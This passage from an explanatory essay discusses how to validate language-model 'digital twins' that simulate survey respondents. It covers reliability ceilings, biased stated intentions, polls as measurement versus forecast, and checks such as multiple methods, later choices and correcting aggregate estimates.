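This is a good result for predicting survey averages. A conventional program trained on half of the surveys reached only 65% on the rest, so the language models seem to have used details in the product descriptions that the program missed. But the researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and they acknowledge they don't know how well the statements would work on other surveys.

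The paper describes the result as 90% of human test–retest reliability, but the two halves of the sample were different people who each took the survey once. The correlation between the halves also isn't the highest a model could reach, for the same reason that retest agreement isn't. If the halves correlated at 0.64, a noise-free model could reach 0.80, so a model that reached 90% of 0.64 would be at only 72% of the maximum.

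A bigger limitation is that the products were hypothetical, so the study couldn't compare people's answers with their purchases. If people overstate their interest in every product equally, the ranking will still be right. But if they overstate it only for refillable bottles, because they like to think of themselves as people who buy them, both halves of the survey will overrate those bottles, and a model that does the same will get a perfect score. Maier and colleagues say that simulated consumers can't fully capture influences on real purchases such as tight budgets and advertising.

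### Is a poll a measurement or a forecast?

Whether stated intentions are the right reference answers depends on what researchers want the answers for. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. A measurement has to be of something that exists and that a number can describe, while a forecast predicts a quantity that isn't known yet, such as a count of ballots. Recht argues that the share of likely voters who would choose a candidate today is much less real than the number of ballots the candidate later receives.

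An election forecaster doesn't need to interview voters. Many experts think that economic growth and a president's approval rating predict elections well, and if a language model predicts them better, people can use its forecasts without believing that it simulates voters. Recht considers language models excellent at prediction, and mentions new work by Eva Vivalt in which they predicted the results of economics experiments surprisingly well. Recht thinks the academic disagreement is about measurement. When the Pew Research Center found that simulated and real respondents gave different answers, Recht asked which answers were right, since the real respondents came from an online panel that may have its own faults.

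A company that wants to forecast sales should score its simulated consumers against actual sales, and then it doesn't matter whether anyone's stated intention was sincere. If the company instead wants to know what people want, sales are only partial evidence, because people also buy what is cheap or nearby.

Whether the nurse will resign within a year is a forecasting question, and her employer will eventually learn the answer. No later event will settle whether she wants recognition, which is a measurement question.

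### Checks that can reveal steady errors

To find systematic errors, researchers have to compare people's answers with evidence that is unlikely to be wrong in the same way. One option is to use several methods with different weaknesses. If the nurse writes "patients" in the staff survey but tells an outside researcher that she wants better pay, at least one answer is incomplete. Two surveys that her employer reads would probably agree even if both were misleading. Methods can also disagree because they measure different things, as with questionnaires and story tests of motives.

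Zhang and Ma apply a broader version of this check, based on the work of the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. On this view, a measure of a psychological quality is valid only if it relates to other things as the theory of that quality predicts. For example, nurses who say they want better pay should be more willing than others to take extra shifts when the rate goes up.

When Zhang and Ma gave twins more relevant information about people, the relationships between the twins' personality scores and other measures became more like those in people. But more than half of the individual questions were linked to their personality traits more strongly or more weakly in the twins than in people. Zhang and Ma use human answers as their standard, so their tests would not detect a self-flattering bias that people and twins share.

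Researchers can also test whether answers predict later choices that matter to the person. If nurses who say that pay comes first are no more likely than others to take a better-paid job, their answers probably don't reflect what motivates them. This check misses goals that people have no chance to act on, as when a nurse wants more money but can't find a better-paid job nearby. Her goal may also change before she gets the chance, and several goals can lead to the same choice.

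A single choice can be as noisy as a survey answer. In the test with 200 participants, people made the same choice in the paid games two weeks later only 53% of the time. Averaging several choices reduces this noise. If a single choice has a reliability of 0.44, the average of four similar choices would have a reliability of about 0.76, provided their errors are unrelated.

Survey methods that hide each person's answer, such as list experiments, can estimate how many people are hiding a goal, but not which people. They also miss motives that people don't know they have. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) explains why such estimates can't fully fix a model. Human data can correct the model's average error, but can't add information about individuals that its predictions lack.

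Fixing the total can even make individual predictions worse. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 nurses mainly want better pay, but only 100 admit it. A model that has learned their recorded answers identifies only those 100, so its predictions are correct for 700 nurses. If the developer then gets the true total from a protected estimate and matches it by switching 300 of the other 900 predictions to "pay" at random, about 100 switches will be right and 200 wrong. The model now has the right total, but its predictions are correct for only about 600 nurses.

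Researchers can also show people the goals a model has inferred and ask them to correct the list. This can reveal goals they forgot to mention and mistakes the model made. But people may accept a wrong guess, or reject a correct one because they want to keep the goal private. If a nurse deletes "wants recognition", the researcher can't tell whether the model was wrong, she was hiding the goal, or she didn't know she had it.

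The corrected list is also a poor reference for testing the model that produced it, because people tend to leave plausible guesses uncorrected. A fairer test would have people write down their goals before they see the model's list.
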